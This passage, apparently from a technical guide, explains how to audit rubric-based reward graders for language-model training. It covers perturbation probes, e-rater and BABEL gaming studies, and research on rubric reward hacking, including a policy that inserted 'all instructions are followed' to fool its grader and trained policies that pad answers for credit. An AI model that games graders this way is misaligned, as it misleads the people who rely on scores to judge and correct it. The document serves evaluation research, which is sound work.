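The auditor starts by choosing varied prompts and collecting several responses to each from the untrained policy, the trained policy and other models. Pairs of responses to the same prompt work best, because GRPO also compares responses within a prompt. Most pairs should come from the responses with the highest rubric totals, including some pairs with equal totals. The auditor should also keep a random sample of pairs, because the selected pairs can't be used to estimate how common disagreements are overall.

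The judges should know the subject and have had no part in writing or applying the rubric. They should not see the criteria, the totals or the source of each response until they have finished. For each pair, they choose the response that is better for the user, say how sure they are and give their main reason.

Some of the pairs should contain responses from people of known skill. For questions about medicines, these could be answers from pharmacy students and experienced pharmacists, mixed with the models' answers. If the blind ratings favour the experienced pharmacists but the rubric favours the students, the rubric may have the fault that Hodges and colleagues reported. But experience doesn't guarantee a good answer, particularly if the pharmacists wrote in a hurry. The auditor can create a more certain difference in quality by copying a response and changing one fact, such as replacing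 4 grams with 8. A judge who misses the change can't be relied on to catch that kind of error.

Judges without a rubric preferred the untrained policy to the trained one in the study by Mahmoud and colleagues, so the auditor should not assume that the trained policy is better.

Suppose an audit covers 200 pairs of high-scoring responses with different totals, and the judges disagree with the rubric on 50. In 40 of these the rubric favours the longer response and the judges favour the shorter, and in 10 it is the other way round. McNemar's test gives (40 − 10)²/50 = 18, far above 3.84, so the two methods clearly treat length differently. The test can't tell whether the rubric rewards padding or the judges undervalue detail. To find out, two people who have the rubric, the verdicts and the judges' reasons classify each disagreement independently and then discuss the cases where they differ.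 The results might look like this:

| What they find | Pairs | What the developer should do |
|---|---|---|
| The judge's reason is sound and part of the construct, but no criterion covers it | 21 | Add the quality to the coverage table |
| A criterion covers the reason but has too little weight to affect the result | 6 | Reconsider the weight |
| The grader misapplied a criterion | 9 | Correct the verdict and check the grader on similar cases |
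| The judge made a factual error or relied on something irrelevant | 8 | Disregard the preference and look for the same bias elsewhere |
| Both choices are reasonable because the construct's definition is unclear | 6 | Decide which quality matters more and revise the definition |

The auditor then groups the 21 omissions by the judges' reasons. If 14 of them concern unsafe doses across many prompts, the developer should add dose safety to the list of qualities that every rubric for medicines must cover. A reason that appears only once, such as praise for a timetable, may not justify a new criterion. Before deciding whether to add that criterion, the auditor can ask other pharmacists whether a timetable would improve the answer.

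## Testing the grader with responses written to exploit it

Judges who compare responses can only notice faults that occur in the responses they read. If every response in the sample gives a safe dose, they won't discover that the rubric has no criterion for unsafe ones. An auditor can instead create the fault deliberately. In a *perturbation probe*, the auditor changes only one property of a response and has the grader score it again. Changing 4 grams to 8 in the short answer about the two medicines was such a probe, and the score stayed at 0.85.

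When a change makes a response worse but doesn't lower its score, the auditor reads the criteria to find out why. If the verdict on any criterion should have changed but didn't, the grader made an error. If no verdict should have changed, the rubric omits the property that got worse. When a grader gives a single rating for the whole rubric, the auditor can still check whether any criterion covers that property, but has no separate verdicts to inspect.

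Other probes, such as adding harmless padding, should leave the score unchanged, and a rise is evidence of construct-irrelevant variance.

### Measuring the effect of a change

One altered response can mislead, so auditors apply the same change to many. Higgins and Heilman (2014), in *Managing What We Can Measure*, proposed a framework for estimating how easily test takers could exploit a scoring program before anyone uses it in a real test. Its basic measure is the average change in score. Higgins, Bejar and colleagues (2019), in *Systems and Methods for Evaluating Susceptibility of Automated Scoring Engines*, an ETS patent, define it in a form equivalent to

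$$I = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big[\mathrm{Score}\big(s(R_i)\big) - \mathrm{Score}(R_i)\Big]$$

Here *R*ᵢ is one of *N* responses and *s* is the transformation, such as repeating the whole text. Higgins and Heilman were interested in tricks that raise scores without improving the content, so a positive *I* was their warning sign. An auditor looking for omissions uses transformations that damage the response, so the warning sign is an *I* close to zero.

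Suppose an auditor takes 100 sound answers to the question about ibuprofen and paracetamol and inserts the sentence "If the pain is bad, you can take up to 8 grams of paracetamol in a day" into each one. The table shows what might happen under four scoring arrangements, using the HealthBench formula without clipping. The five original criteria are worth 20 points in total.

| Rubric and grader | Answers that lose points | *I* | *I* with a perfect grader | Diagnosis |
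|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five original criteria | 0 | 0.00 | 0.00 | Rubric omission |
| With a −10 penalty for unsafe doses, careless grader | 20 | −0.10 | −0.50 | Grader error |
| With a −1 penalty, accurate grader | 100 | −0.05 | −0.05 | Rubric omission (almost no weight) |
| With a −10 penalty, accurate grader | 100 | −0.50 | −0.50 | None |

The averages in the second and third rows are similar but have different causes, so the auditor has to look at the individual answers as well as the average. An average can also be zero because rises in some answers' scores cancel out falls in others.

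Two comparisons make the result easier to interpret. Scoring the unaltered answers twice shows how much the grader's scores vary on the same text. Inserting a true sentence of the same length, such as one warning against taking more than 4 grams, shows whether the extra text affects the score. If the true and false sentences have the same effect, the score doesn't depend on which is true. Even if none of the 100 answers loses points, the grader could still be penalizing the false sentence up to about 3% of the time.

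### Experts try to fool an essay scorer

ETS has used tests like this on e-rater, its essay-scoring program, for over two decades. For *Stumping e-rater* (2001), Powers, Burstein and colleagues invited experts to write essays that the program would score higher or lower than they deserved. The experts came from fields such as writing, linguistics, language testing and software, according to *Machine Scoring Fails the Test*, a 2013 statement by NCTE, an American association of English teachers. They submitted 63 essays, which human readers and e-rater scored on the same six-point scale.

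The experts expected e-rater to score 30 of the essays too high, and they were right about 26 of them (87%). They expected it to score another 24 too low and were right about only 10 (42%). E-rater scored eight of the 26 inflated essays at least two points higher than the readers did. Lowering scores was probably harder because e-rater measures length, correctness and organisation, and good writers tend to produce long, correct and well-organised essays even when they are trying to do badly. This matters for rubric rewards because training pushes scores up, which was the easier direction.

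The most successful way to inflate an e-rater score was to repeat the same paragraphs several times. Another was to repeat a paragraph after rewording its first sentence, replacing a few key words and reordering the other sentences. Essays with rambling and faulty logic also received inflated scores if they used relevant words and complex sentences. By contrast, NCTE reports that e-rater gave too little credit to essays with subtle transitions or frequent literary allusions.

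E-rater came within one point of a human reader's score 94% of the time on the ordinary essays described earlier. On the essays written to fool it, it did so about 65% of the time, although two human readers still came within one point of each other 92% of the time. E-rater's high agreement with human readers on ordinary essays was therefore a poor guide to how it would score essays written to exploit it.

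Each of these essays differed from a normal essay in many ways at once. Bejar, Flor and colleagues (2014) ran a more controlled test in *On the Vulnerability of Automated Scoring to Construct-Irrelevant Response Strategies (CIRS)*. They used software to replace up to 5% of the words in real Graduate Record Examinations (GRE) essays, chosen at random, with longer and rarer synonyms. A student could imitate this by memorising a list of substitutions. Between 80% and 90% of the essays kept the same score.

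This result is reassuring about small changes to vocabulary, but it may understate the effect. E-rater's features include average word length, so the unrounded scores would normally have changed at least slightly, and the unchanged scores were presumably rounded. The 5% limit also allows only ten substitutions in a 200-word essay.

### Fluent nonsense and the program that detects it

In 2014 Les Perelman, who directed writing programmes at MIT, and three undergraduates built the BABEL Generator, which takes up to three keywords and produces an essay of grammatical-looking nonsense full of long, rare words. One of its sentences reads "Gravity catalyzes brains to transmit pendulums to remuneration."

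*The BABEL Generator and E-Rater* (Perelman, 2020) reports on 38 of these essays, which Perelman submitted to ETS's practice website for the GRE. All scored between 4 and 6 out of 6, and 16 received the top score. Fourteen of those 16 had 950 to 999 words. Perelman had lengthened the essays by generating two from the same keywords and mixing their paragraphs.

The importance of length was unsurprising because e-rater measured development by the average length of an essay's parts, as Perelman points out in an earlier chapter, *Construct Validity, Length, Score, and Time in Holistically Graded Writing Assessments*. Perelman compares such features to the books in a house. Someone with a large library is probably well read, but anyone can buy a lot of books without reading them.

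BABEL is an extreme test because its essays have the features e-rater measured but almost no meaning. They scored high because none of those features covered whether a sentence made sense, not because e-rater computed the features incorrectly.

ETS responded by developing a detector for BABEL essays. For *Developing an e-rater Advisory to Detect Babel-generated Essays*, Cahill, Chodorow and Flor (2018) generated 106,239 of these essays for five writing tasks from three tests. The 2014 version of e-rater gave most of them a 4 or 5, and none of its existing warnings for unusual essays went off. A 2016 version, which had new features for coherence, grammar and the use of sources, gave noticeably lower scores on three of the tasks. Scores hardly changed on the fourth task and didn't change on the fifth, which asked for a summary of two sources.

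Cahill and colleagues then trained a classifier to distinguish BABEL essays from real ones with similar e-rater scores. Using only the features e-rater already calculated, it classified all 41,260 test essays correctly. This was possible because BABEL's vocabulary was far rarer than any student's. E-rater had counted this extreme rarity in an essay's favor, but the classifier could use it to detect nonsense.

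To check whether the detector also flagged honest students, the researchers ran it on 434,656 essays from real tests. They report that it flagged 76, although the counts for the five tasks in their table add up to 90. Either count is about one essay in 5,000. According to the table, human readers had judged all but one of the flagged essays unscorable or given them the lowest score of 1.

### What the detector did and did not fix

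Perelman replied that the detector "solves a problem that does not exist", because no student can run BABEL in an examination room. But students can memorise long words and pad their paragraphs, and Perelman expects the detector to miss essays written that way. If machines score important tests, teachers will have a reason to teach these habits. Perelman also objects that the newer e-rater still gave moderate to high scores to gibberish, and that the 5% limit in the synonym study was too low to reveal the problem.

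Cahill and colleagues agree with part of this. They acknowledge that their detector detects only one trick, that students are unlikely to write anything like a BABEL essay, and that a real essay with some nonsense mixed in would be harder to catch. They call for a research programme to find weaknesses in what e-rater measures and "expand the construct representation" of the system. As a first step, they measured how closely the words in each essay are related in meaning. On four of the tasks, the most cohesive BABEL essays only matched the least cohesive real ones. On the summary task, the two groups overlapped much more.

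Perelman is right that the detector left the scoring formula as narrow as before. It only determines whether an essay goes to a person (or gets zero if no person is available), so it can't help e-rater detect a weak argument in an essay that passes. But the 2016 version added new features and gave lower scores on three tasks, which suggests that ETS was doing more than blocking a single trick. The high scores on the practice website don't mean that BABEL essays would have succeeded on the real GRE, where a trained reader also scored each essay.

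Evidence from real test takers supports the concern about coaching, though less dramatically. Bridgeman, Trapani and Attali, in *Comparison of Human and Machine Scoring of Essays* (2012), found that test takers in mainland China averaged 3.74 from e-rater and 3.29 from human readers on one GRE task. They suggest that coaching schools there encouraged students to memorise long passages of correct but generic text. The gap was smaller on a task where such passages would be harder to use, which is consistent with this explanation but doesn't prove it. Expert readers later examined essays with very different human and e-rater scores and concluded that e-rater gave too much weight to length, penalised language errors too lightly and sometimes gave too little weight to content.

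The education company Pearson has had a similar problem with its English test, because websites and social media offer ready-made essays with blanks to fill in. In *Automatic Detection of Inauthentic Templated Responses in English Language Assessments*, Samant, Becker and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier that compares each response with a list of known templates. In a test on 106 responses, it caught 32 of the 55 that relied heavily on templates and flagged none of the other 51.

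Once Pearson started using the classifier, the share of responses it flagged fell steadily. Recent responses and online discussions showed that test takers had switched to new templates. Detections jumped after each update to the classifier, then declined again. The classifier may still have done some good, since Samant and colleagues noticed online advisers telling test takers to address the question and write correct English. A policy can also find new ways to score well after a developer blocks an old one, even without online advice.

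### Tests of language-model scorers

A language model can interpret a sentence, so repetition or rare words should be less likely to inflate its scores. *Measuring What Matters—or What's Convenient?* (Walsh and Ivan, March 2026) tested this on a system that scores short written answers about workplace and study situations. GPT-5-generation models identify relevant features in an answer, and a regression combines these into a score from 1 to 5. The scores are meant to measure skills such as collaboration, so spelling and elegant prose should not affect them.

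The researchers altered 545 answers from 318 students in several ways and scored them again.

| Change to the answers | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 3.11 |
| Repeat the whole answer | 2.82 |
| Add a sentence naming the skill being tested | 3.09 |
| Add a restatement of the scenario | 3.12 |
| Add a stock sentence about being respectful and non-judgmental | 3.28 |
| Match the answer with a different question about the same skill | 2.38 |
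| Match the answer with a question about a different skill | 1.69 |

Padding the answers by restating the scenario made them 77% longer but did not raise their scores. Repeating the whole answer, the most effective trick in 2001, lowered the score. Walsh and Ivan treat this as a sign that the system rewards precision. However, if the test is not meant to measure writing quality, the drop could itself be a small amount of construct-irrelevant variance, because the repeated answer contains the same evidence of skill.

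Spelling mistakes also had little effect on scores, even with random edits to as many as 30% of the characters. Rewriting the answers in simpler or more complex language made a small difference, with an average score of 2.89 for the simplest versions and 3.22 for the most complex. The simplest versions were about a fifth shorter than the originals, so the rewriting may have removed some content.

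Some older weaknesses remain in milder forms. Adding a memorised sentence still raised scores by 0.17 points on average. Walsh and Ivan note that the sentence has some relevant content, but a student could add it to any answer without having the skill it describes. The system also penalised irrelevant answers heavily, but 65% of the answers matched with a question about a different skill still scored above the minimum of 1. Ding, Riordan and colleagues (2020), in *Don’t take “nswvtnvakgxpm” for an answer*, had reported that earlier programs for scoring short answers were surprisingly vulnerable to adversarial input.

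Not every grader is immune to repetition. Walsh and Ivan cite a 2025 study in which repeating the response raised the scores from a different transformer-based system by an average of 0.93 points on a six-point scale. Their own results come from one system on one test, and both work for the company that runs it. A developer using another grader, particularly one based on a weaker model, would need to repeat their experiments.

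For an auditor worried about omissions, the main limitation is the choice of changes. Most were irrelevant additions or changes of style, which tested whether the score stayed the same when it should have. Only the mismatched answers tested whether the score fell when an answer did its task clearly worse. None of the changes added a false claim or harmful advice to an otherwise good answer, so a grader could pass all of these tests and still reward an answer that recommends an unsafe dose.

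### Choosing what to change

The last column of the coverage table lists what an answer could get wrong without losing points. To test for omissions in the rubric, the auditor can turn each entry into an altered response, for example by removing the dose of ibuprofen or adding a false reason why the two medicines are safe together. An expert should confirm that each change makes the response worse, because otherwise an unchanged score might be correct.

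The size of the change matters too. Replacing 5% of the words with less common synonyms rarely affected e-rater's score, but long essays made almost entirely of uncommon words could receive a 6. An auditor who tried only the smaller change could have dismissed the weakness.

Changes can also have a larger effect together than separately. Higgins and colleagues tested three scoring programs on ten questions by repeating responses, adding words from the question and adding academic vocabulary, in various amounts and combinations. Repeating the response two extra times raised one program's scores by only 0.18 points on average, but the best combination raised them by more than a point on four of the ten questions. When there are too many combinations to try, the search methods suggested in the patent can drop unpromising ones early.

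An automated search still covers only the transformations someone has put into it. Repetition and academic words were included because people already suspected that scoring programs rewarded them. An auditor who has never thought of the warning about cold remedies won't write a probe that removes it, so a rubric that omits the warning could pass every other probe. Inviting outside experts to attack the grader freely, as ETS did in 2001, brings in more ideas, but those experts can still overlook the same things as the people who wrote the rubric.

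## Separating grader errors from rubric omissions in a training run

A probe works only if someone thinks of the fault to insert, whereas training makes whatever raises the score more common, including faults nobody had in mind. A developer can therefore look for rubric omissions by examining what a policy writes after training. But if the score has risen and the answers have got worse, the cause could be grader error, a rubric omission or both. Mahmoud and colleagues, at the data company Scale AI, used two comparisons to separate the two causes.

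In the first comparison, better graders apply the same rubric to the same responses, so any difference in scores comes from how the graders applied the criteria. In the second, the better graders compare the responses again without the rubric. For the two medicines, the first comparison would identify the grader that overlooked the 8-gram dose, and the second would identify the rubric that has no criterion for it.

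The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on 12,519 medical prompts and, separately, on 19,806 science prompts, using RubricHub's rubrics. They ran each subject twice, changing only the training grader from a weak one, GPT-4o-mini, to a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B, an open model that costs much more to run. A panel of three frontier models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) served as the reference and took no part in training. On the untrained model's responses, the weak grader agreed with the panel's majority on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of science criteria. The strong grader agreed on 92% of both.

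### Same rubric, better graders

With the weak grader, the training score rose sharply in both subjects, while the panel's score for the same responses rose much less and then levelled off. To measure how much of the new credit was undeserved, Mahmoud and colleagues checked 300 test prompts per subject every 25 training steps. They found the criteria that the training grader now credited but had not credited at the previous check. The *exploitation rate* is the share of this new credit, by weight, that all three panel members rejected:

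$$E_t = \frac{\sum w\,N_t\,J_t}{\sum w\,N_t}$$

Here *w* is a criterion's weight, *N* is 1 if the credit is new, and *J* is 1 if the whole panel rejects it. If the training grader starts crediting criteria worth 50 points and the whole panel rejects criteria worth 20 of those points, the rate is 40%.

| Training grader | Medical | Science |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
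| Strong | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

Larger policies did not protect against a weak grader. When the researchers repeated the medical run with the weak grader, using policies of 14 and 32 billion parameters, the rate again started near 39% and rose by about 25 points.

The 65% rate applies only to new credit, not to the total score. It could also rise without any growth in undeserved credit, because verdicts that flip at random count as new credit and make up a larger share of it once real improvement slows. HealthBench provides separate evidence that the weak grader did harm. The policy trained with it peaked at 29.3% after 200 steps and fell to 27.7% by step 450, losing about a fifth of its gain. The policy trained with the strong grader reached 31.9% and finished at 31.6%.

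Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) found a similar divergence with newer Qwen3 models in *Rubric Dropout*, a paper on randomly leaving out criteria during training. GPT-4o-mini again supplied the reward, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the stronger grader. On HealthBench-Hard, the training grader's score for the 8-billion-parameter policy rose to 72%, while the stronger grader's score peaked at 31% around step 240 and then declined.

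Yang and colleagues treat this divergence as the warning sign and ignore the size of the gap. A grader that is always too generous by the same amount produces a constant gap but can't make one score fall while the other rises. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the test is not conclusive, because the stronger grader's errors might change as the policy's style changes.

### How graders give undeserved credit

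Across the four main runs, Mahmoud and colleagues collected 53,447 cases of new credit that the panel rejected. A language model described what had gone wrong in each, and the researchers grouped the descriptions into three kinds of error. The examples here are invented.

| Kind of error | Share of cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Credits a criterion with several parts when only some are met | 36.0% | The criterion requires warnings about stomach ulcers and kidney disease, but the answer mentions only ulcers |
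| Treats something unstated as if the answer had stated it | 34.6% | The criterion requires a daily maximum, but the answer only says not to take too much |
| Accepts a related or more general point | 29.4% | The criterion requires a warning about liver damage, but the answer mentions side effects in general |

The weak grader made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but the three kinds occurred in nearly the same proportions. Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that these kinds of error reflect basic limits of grading by language models. The wording of the criteria could also explain the similarity, since all the runs used rubrics from the same collection.

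*MetaRubric* examines an extreme case, in which the response lacks the required content altogether. A patient with a stent asks how often to have check-ups and whether this varies by region. The rubric requires the response to ask where the patient lives. The response mentions only that guidelines differ between regions, yet the grader marks the criterion as met.

To find out how often credit depends on the required content, the researchers took 1,000 responses that had earned credit on a particular criterion. GPT-5.5 made two edited versions of each. One removed everything that could meet the criterion, and the other removed only general statements irrelevant to it.

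| Grader | Still gives credit after losing the required content | Still gives credit after losing general statements |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 82.0% | 93.1% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 69.8% | 95.0% |

The second column shows how often responses kept their credit after an edit that shouldn't matter. The rate was only 11 percentage points lower with GPT-4o-mini, and 25 lower with GPT-5.4-mini, when the edit removed the required content. Some of the original responses may never have contained that content, leaving the first edit nothing to remove. But then the grader was wrong to give them credit in the first place, so the finding is still evidence of grader error.

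A single undeserved award can make GRPO reinforce a response it would otherwise discourage. Suppose three responses score 0.50 and a fourth scores 0.60, including 0.20 that the grader gave for a question the response doesn't contain. The group's mean is 0.525, so training makes the fourth response more likely. Without the undeserved credit, it would score 0.40, below the new mean of 0.475, and training would make it less likely.

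Graders may also credit content missing from a response because they can see the answer elsewhere. In *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) hide the image in visual questions from the grader because it might use the image to work out the answer itself and credit a response that never gives it.

### Warning signs that don't need a panel

Running three frontier models at every checkpoint is expensive. Mahmoud and colleagues also propose the *self-internalization gap*, which uses only the policy's own probabilities. They put the rubric in the policy's instructions and sample ten responses to each test prompt. They then measure how likely the same policy is to produce those responses with the rubric and without it:

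$$\Delta = \mathrm{mean}\big[\ell_{\text{without rubric}} - \ell_{\text{with rubric}}\big]$$

Each ℓ is the average log-probability per token. If ℓ is −0.9 with the rubric and −1.2 without it, the gap is −0.3. The gap moves towards zero as the policy learns to write without the rubric as it would with it.

In all four runs, the gap closely followed the panel's score, with correlations of 0.91 to 0.97, and came closest to zero within 100 steps of the panel's peak. The training grader's score peaked at or near the end of every run, so with the weak grader it provided no signal to stop earlier. The method depends on the policy answering well when it can see the rubric. In the weak medical run, the panel scored responses written with the rubric visible at 0.75 to 0.83, while the policy's ordinary responses never scored above 0.38.

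A rubric omission can't be detected from the gap. The comparison responses come from a policy trained to satisfy the rubric, so if no criterion covers safe doses, the gap can shrink while the doses become less safe. In the medical run with the strong grader, the gap kept shrinking until the final checkpoint, even though judges without the rubric rated that checkpoint worse than the untrained model.

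Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, deliberately created grader errors by training Qwen3-4B on a rubric score plus a bonus for an irrelevant feature, such as certain words, a fixed format or praise for its own answer. They used the rubric score without the bonus as the reference. In six of eight runs, the policy learned to exploit the bonus, starting between steps 68 and 478. Exploitation began earlier when the feature was already more common in successful responses.

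Wang and colleagues also built an agent to find where exploitation began from the training logs, without access to the bonus or the reference score. Its best version was within 16 steps in five of the six runs and 82 steps late in the other. These results don't show how often it would raise a false alarm on a sound run. More importantly for omissions, they defined exploitation as a gap between two scores based on the same rubric. A policy that exploited an omission could raise both scores together, so their experiment reproduces grader errors but not rubric omissions.

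### Same graders, no rubric

The second comparison is easiest to interpret when the training grader made few errors, so the main result comes from the medical run with the strong grader. The panel compared the final policy's responses with the untrained model's on 500 prompts. With the rubrics, the judges preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts. Without them, they preferred the untrained model on 78.4%. On the 432 prompts where neither comparison ended in a tie, the majority verdicts were:

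| | Without the rubric: untrained model better | Without the rubric: trained model better |
|---|---|---|
| **With the rubric: untrained model better** | 51 | 8 |
| **With the rubric: trained model better** | 304 | 69 |

The two methods disagreed on 312 prompts, and on 304 of these only the judges with the rubric preferred the trained model. The training grader's remaining errors can't fully explain this. They might have encouraged some bad habits, but the judges who applied the rubric themselves still preferred the trained model. The rubric must therefore have put too little weight on whatever the judges without it disliked.

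The judges without the rubric also rated several qualities from 1 to 7. The last column gives the changes when the researchers repeated the comparison on HealthBench prompts.

| Quality | Untrained | Trained | Change | Change on HealthBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 | +0.84 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 | −0.42 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 | −1.38 |
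| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 | −0.27 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 | +0.03 |
| Overall quality | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 | −0.24 |

These changes fit the imbalance in RubricHub, where presence criteria carry about 90% of the weight. During training, the share of presence criteria that responses met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of absence criteria they met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. The largest gain was on safety disclaimers, from 25.6% to 60.4%, and a policy can often meet such criteria with a stock sentence. The share met fell from 59.4% to 53.0% for criteria that forbid something specific.

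Average answer length grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters, and the number of false claims also rose. For a given prompt, checkpoints that met more presence criteria tended to make more claims (a correlation of 0.44) and more false ones (0.20), but the proportion of false claims was no higher (−0.01). This suggests that the extra errors came mostly from making more claims, and that each claim was about as reliable as before. The judges' correctness scale also counts errors, so a longer answer can get a lower rating even if its error rate is unchanged. Each additional false claim could still harm a patient.

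The loss was much smaller on HealthBench. Mahmoud and colleagues link this to HealthBench's better balance of presence and absence criteria. But that balance can't explain the smaller fall in overall quality ratings, because the policy was trained on RubricHub's rubrics and the judges giving those ratings saw no rubric. A more likely reason is that responses to HealthBench prompts grew less, by a factor of 1.7 instead of 2.8.

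A better training grader reduced the loss in quality. In medicine, overall quality fell by 2.26 points with the weak grader and by about 1 with the strong one. In science, it fell by 1.65 points with the weak grader and 0.31 with the strong one. Even in the science run with the strong grader, the trained model won only 37.6% of comparisons made without the rubric. A developer who sees this pattern should expect a better grader to recover part of the lost quality, and should check the rubric for omissions that could explain the rest.

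### How far to trust the judges

All of these results use language models as the reference. Mahmoud and colleagues also compared the graders with medical and science experts on individual criteria. The panel members scored 79 to 81 on macro-F1, which weights "met" and "not met" verdicts equally, while the strong training grader scored about 80 and the weak one about 75. Yet each panel member agreed with the majority of the other two on 95% to 97% of criteria in the study's own data. The two comparisons use different measures and data, but they suggest that the panel members may share some errors, which comparing them with one another would not reveal.

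A policy can also learn to exploit weaknesses that the reference grader shares with the training grader. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on grader errors, describes an experiment in which a policy trained against a reasoning judge learned to write outputs that also fooled the reference judge. The policy achieved an 89.6% win rate on a creative writing benchmark.

Mahmoud and colleagues trained only once in each configuration, so they can't say how much the results would vary between runs. Their evidence that presence criteria caused the loss is also correlational, because they did not train a matching policy on a rubric with a different balance.

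Other researchers have since found the same reversal in medicine. *Eat Your Precision* (Ryu, Kim and colleagues, 2026) used the original study's policy, rubric collection and instructions for judging without a rubric, but a different training grader. After standard rubric training, the policy beat the untrained model on only 3.1% of medical prompts and 38.6% of science prompts. The share of presence criteria its responses met rose by 15.0 percentage points, and the share of absence criteria they met fell by 3.2 points, close to the changes in the original study.

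The shared judging instructions are a weakness of this replication. They require ratings of correctness, conciseness and relevance, and favour a short accurate answer over a longer one with several errors. Even judges without the rubric were therefore following general criteria that penalise what rubric training produces. A policy trained with one of Ryu and colleagues' experimental methods won 20.7% of medical comparisons under these instructions and 88.6% under another set. They did not report results for the standard rubric reward under the second set, so it is uncertain whether the reversal would have held.

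*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) adds evidence from newer policies, with three training runs per method. After rubric training in medicine, DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred the untrained model in 66% of pairs and GPT-5.6-luna did in 94%. In science, they preferred it in 1% and 90% of pairs, respectively, so a developer using only one judge could reach a different conclusion about the same policy depending on which one they chose. In writing, both overwhelmingly preferred the trained model. The preference for the untrained model is therefore well supported in medicine but isn't a general result of rubric training.

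### Criteria kept out of training

The uncertainty about overall preferences is a reason to add an audit with explicit criteria. The audit uses *held-out criteria*, which the developer never uses in the reward. The auditor applies them to responses from before and after training, much as school researchers compare gains on a rewarded test with gains on an audit measure. A lower score on a criterion after training shows what got worse, which an overall preference alone does not.

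*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* trained Qwen3-4B on RubricHub's medical rubrics and then scored it with two sets of HealthBench criteria. Physicians wrote the first set for particular conversations. The second set, the consensus criteria, covers important decisions, such as whether the response clearly tells the user to seek emergency care. DeepSeek-V4-Pro graded the responses against both sets.

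| | Untrained | After rubric training |
|---|---|---|
| Criteria for particular conversations | 26.6 | 32.1 |
| Consensus criteria | 54.1 | 26.0 |

The same grader scored both sets, so a difference between graders can't explain why one score rose and the other fell by more than half. When a parent wrote that their baby had a fever, the trained policy replied with more than 10,000 characters and failed both consensus criteria for that case. One criterion required that the advice to seek care not be buried in a long text.

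The researchers think the main cause is summing points across criteria, rather than missing criteria. Summing lets a response make up for a bad decision by mentioning many easier things. To test this, they grouped the training criteria without changing their wording, and gave credit for a group only if the response met every criterion in it. This raised the consensus score after training from 26.0 to 34.9, recovering about a third of the loss. Halving the maximum response length made responses 42% shorter but raised the score only to 27.1, so length alone doesn't explain the loss.

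This is good evidence that how criteria are combined matters. But two thirds of the loss remained, and missing criteria could explain some of it. The two explanations also overlap, because a criterion whose points are easy to replace can have almost as little influence as a missing one.

The researchers also edited the untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases. Deleting the key recommendation lowered the reward by 0.9 points, while naming an extra checklist item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3. The rubrics may have given the recommendation too little weight, or the grader may have kept giving credit for it after the deletion, as happened in *MetaRubric*'s deletion test. Having a stronger grader score the same edits would help distinguish these explanations.

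### Choosing who writes the held-out criteria

The simplest way to get held-out criteria is to set aside some of the original rubric's criteria. Suppose one author writes ten criteria about the two medicines, and the developer trains on seven and keeps three for the audit. If the author never thought about unsafe doses, none of the three will mention them. A gain on these three shows that the policy learned more than the exact items in its reward, but it doesn't show what the author overlooked.

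Generated criteria have the same problem. According to Chen and colleagues, rubrics written by one language model tend to be consistent with each other but differ considerably from those of other models. A second list from the same model is therefore likely to repeat the first list's omissions, so it's better to use a different model. But different models still omit some of the same things, such as the limits on feasibility and safety that generated rubrics missed in RubricBench. Generated criteria can also be trivial. Zhang and colleagues rated 17.9% of them at the lowest level of necessity, compared with 10.1% of human-written ones, so a lower score on an audit that uses generated criteria isn't always a real loss in quality.

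Human-written criteria don't guarantee a useful audit either. Physicians wrote both sets of HealthBench criteria in the table above, and the policy had trained on neither. An auditor who used only the conversation-specific criteria would have concluded that training had worked. Most of HealthBench's weight is also on presence criteria, so a policy can improve on them for the same reason it improved on its training reward.

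The auditor should therefore ask for held-out criteria that differ from the rubric's in kind as well as in author. One good source is the list of harmful mistakes that experts write before seeing the rubric, which the auditor can turn into absence criteria. For the two medicines, these might penalise an unsafe dose or urgent advice that comes too late in the answer.

When the criteria have to come from a model, having it approach the source document from several structural angles helps more than having it generate a longer list. *The Coverage Selection Gap* (2026) found that this covered more of the reference criteria. Many of the criteria missing from the final short rubrics were already among the candidates, but the ranking method had not selected them. A language model judged which criteria matched, and no human checked its judgements. A developer who shortens a generated list could therefore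 keep the rejected candidates for the audit, after an expert has removed the trivial ones.

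## Repairing a rubric that leaves something out

Once an audit has found an omission, the developer can add the missing content or change the influence of the existing criteria. Changing their influence takes less work, but it works only if the rubric already has a criterion for whatever went wrong.

### Checking whether new weights are enough

*When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (2026) describes a way to derive the weights of a rubric's criteria from preferences. Someone compares a few pairs of responses, and each preference rules out any weights that would give the rejected response the higher total. If no weights remain, no weighted sum of the existing criteria can reproduce all the preferences. Any weights that remain still need a separate audit.

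In the example of the two medicines, a single comparison is enough to show that no set of positive weights can make the short answer score higher than the long one. The long answer meets every criterion that the short one meets and one more, so the developer has to add or reword a criterion.

When each response meets a criterion that the other fails, changing the weights may be enough. If several preferences can't all be satisfied, the judges may have been inconsistent, so it is worth rereading the pairs before writing new criteria.

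### Adding criteria for error, excess and irrelevance

The most direct repair is to add the missing criterion. In collections like RubricHub, where about 90% of the weight is on criteria that reward including something, this mostly means adding criteria that penalise false claims, needless length and material that doesn't answer the question.

*AdvancedIF* (He, Li et al., 2025) added two criteria to every rubric when training a model to follow complex instructions. In early runs, the model had started to write sentences such as "all instructions are followed" in its responses, which misled the grader into giving credit. The first new criterion is that the response contains no odd artifacts, such as long self-evaluations. The second is that the response is complete, with no sentence cut off at the end. The model earned a reward only if it met every criterion, so failing either of these meant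 no reward.

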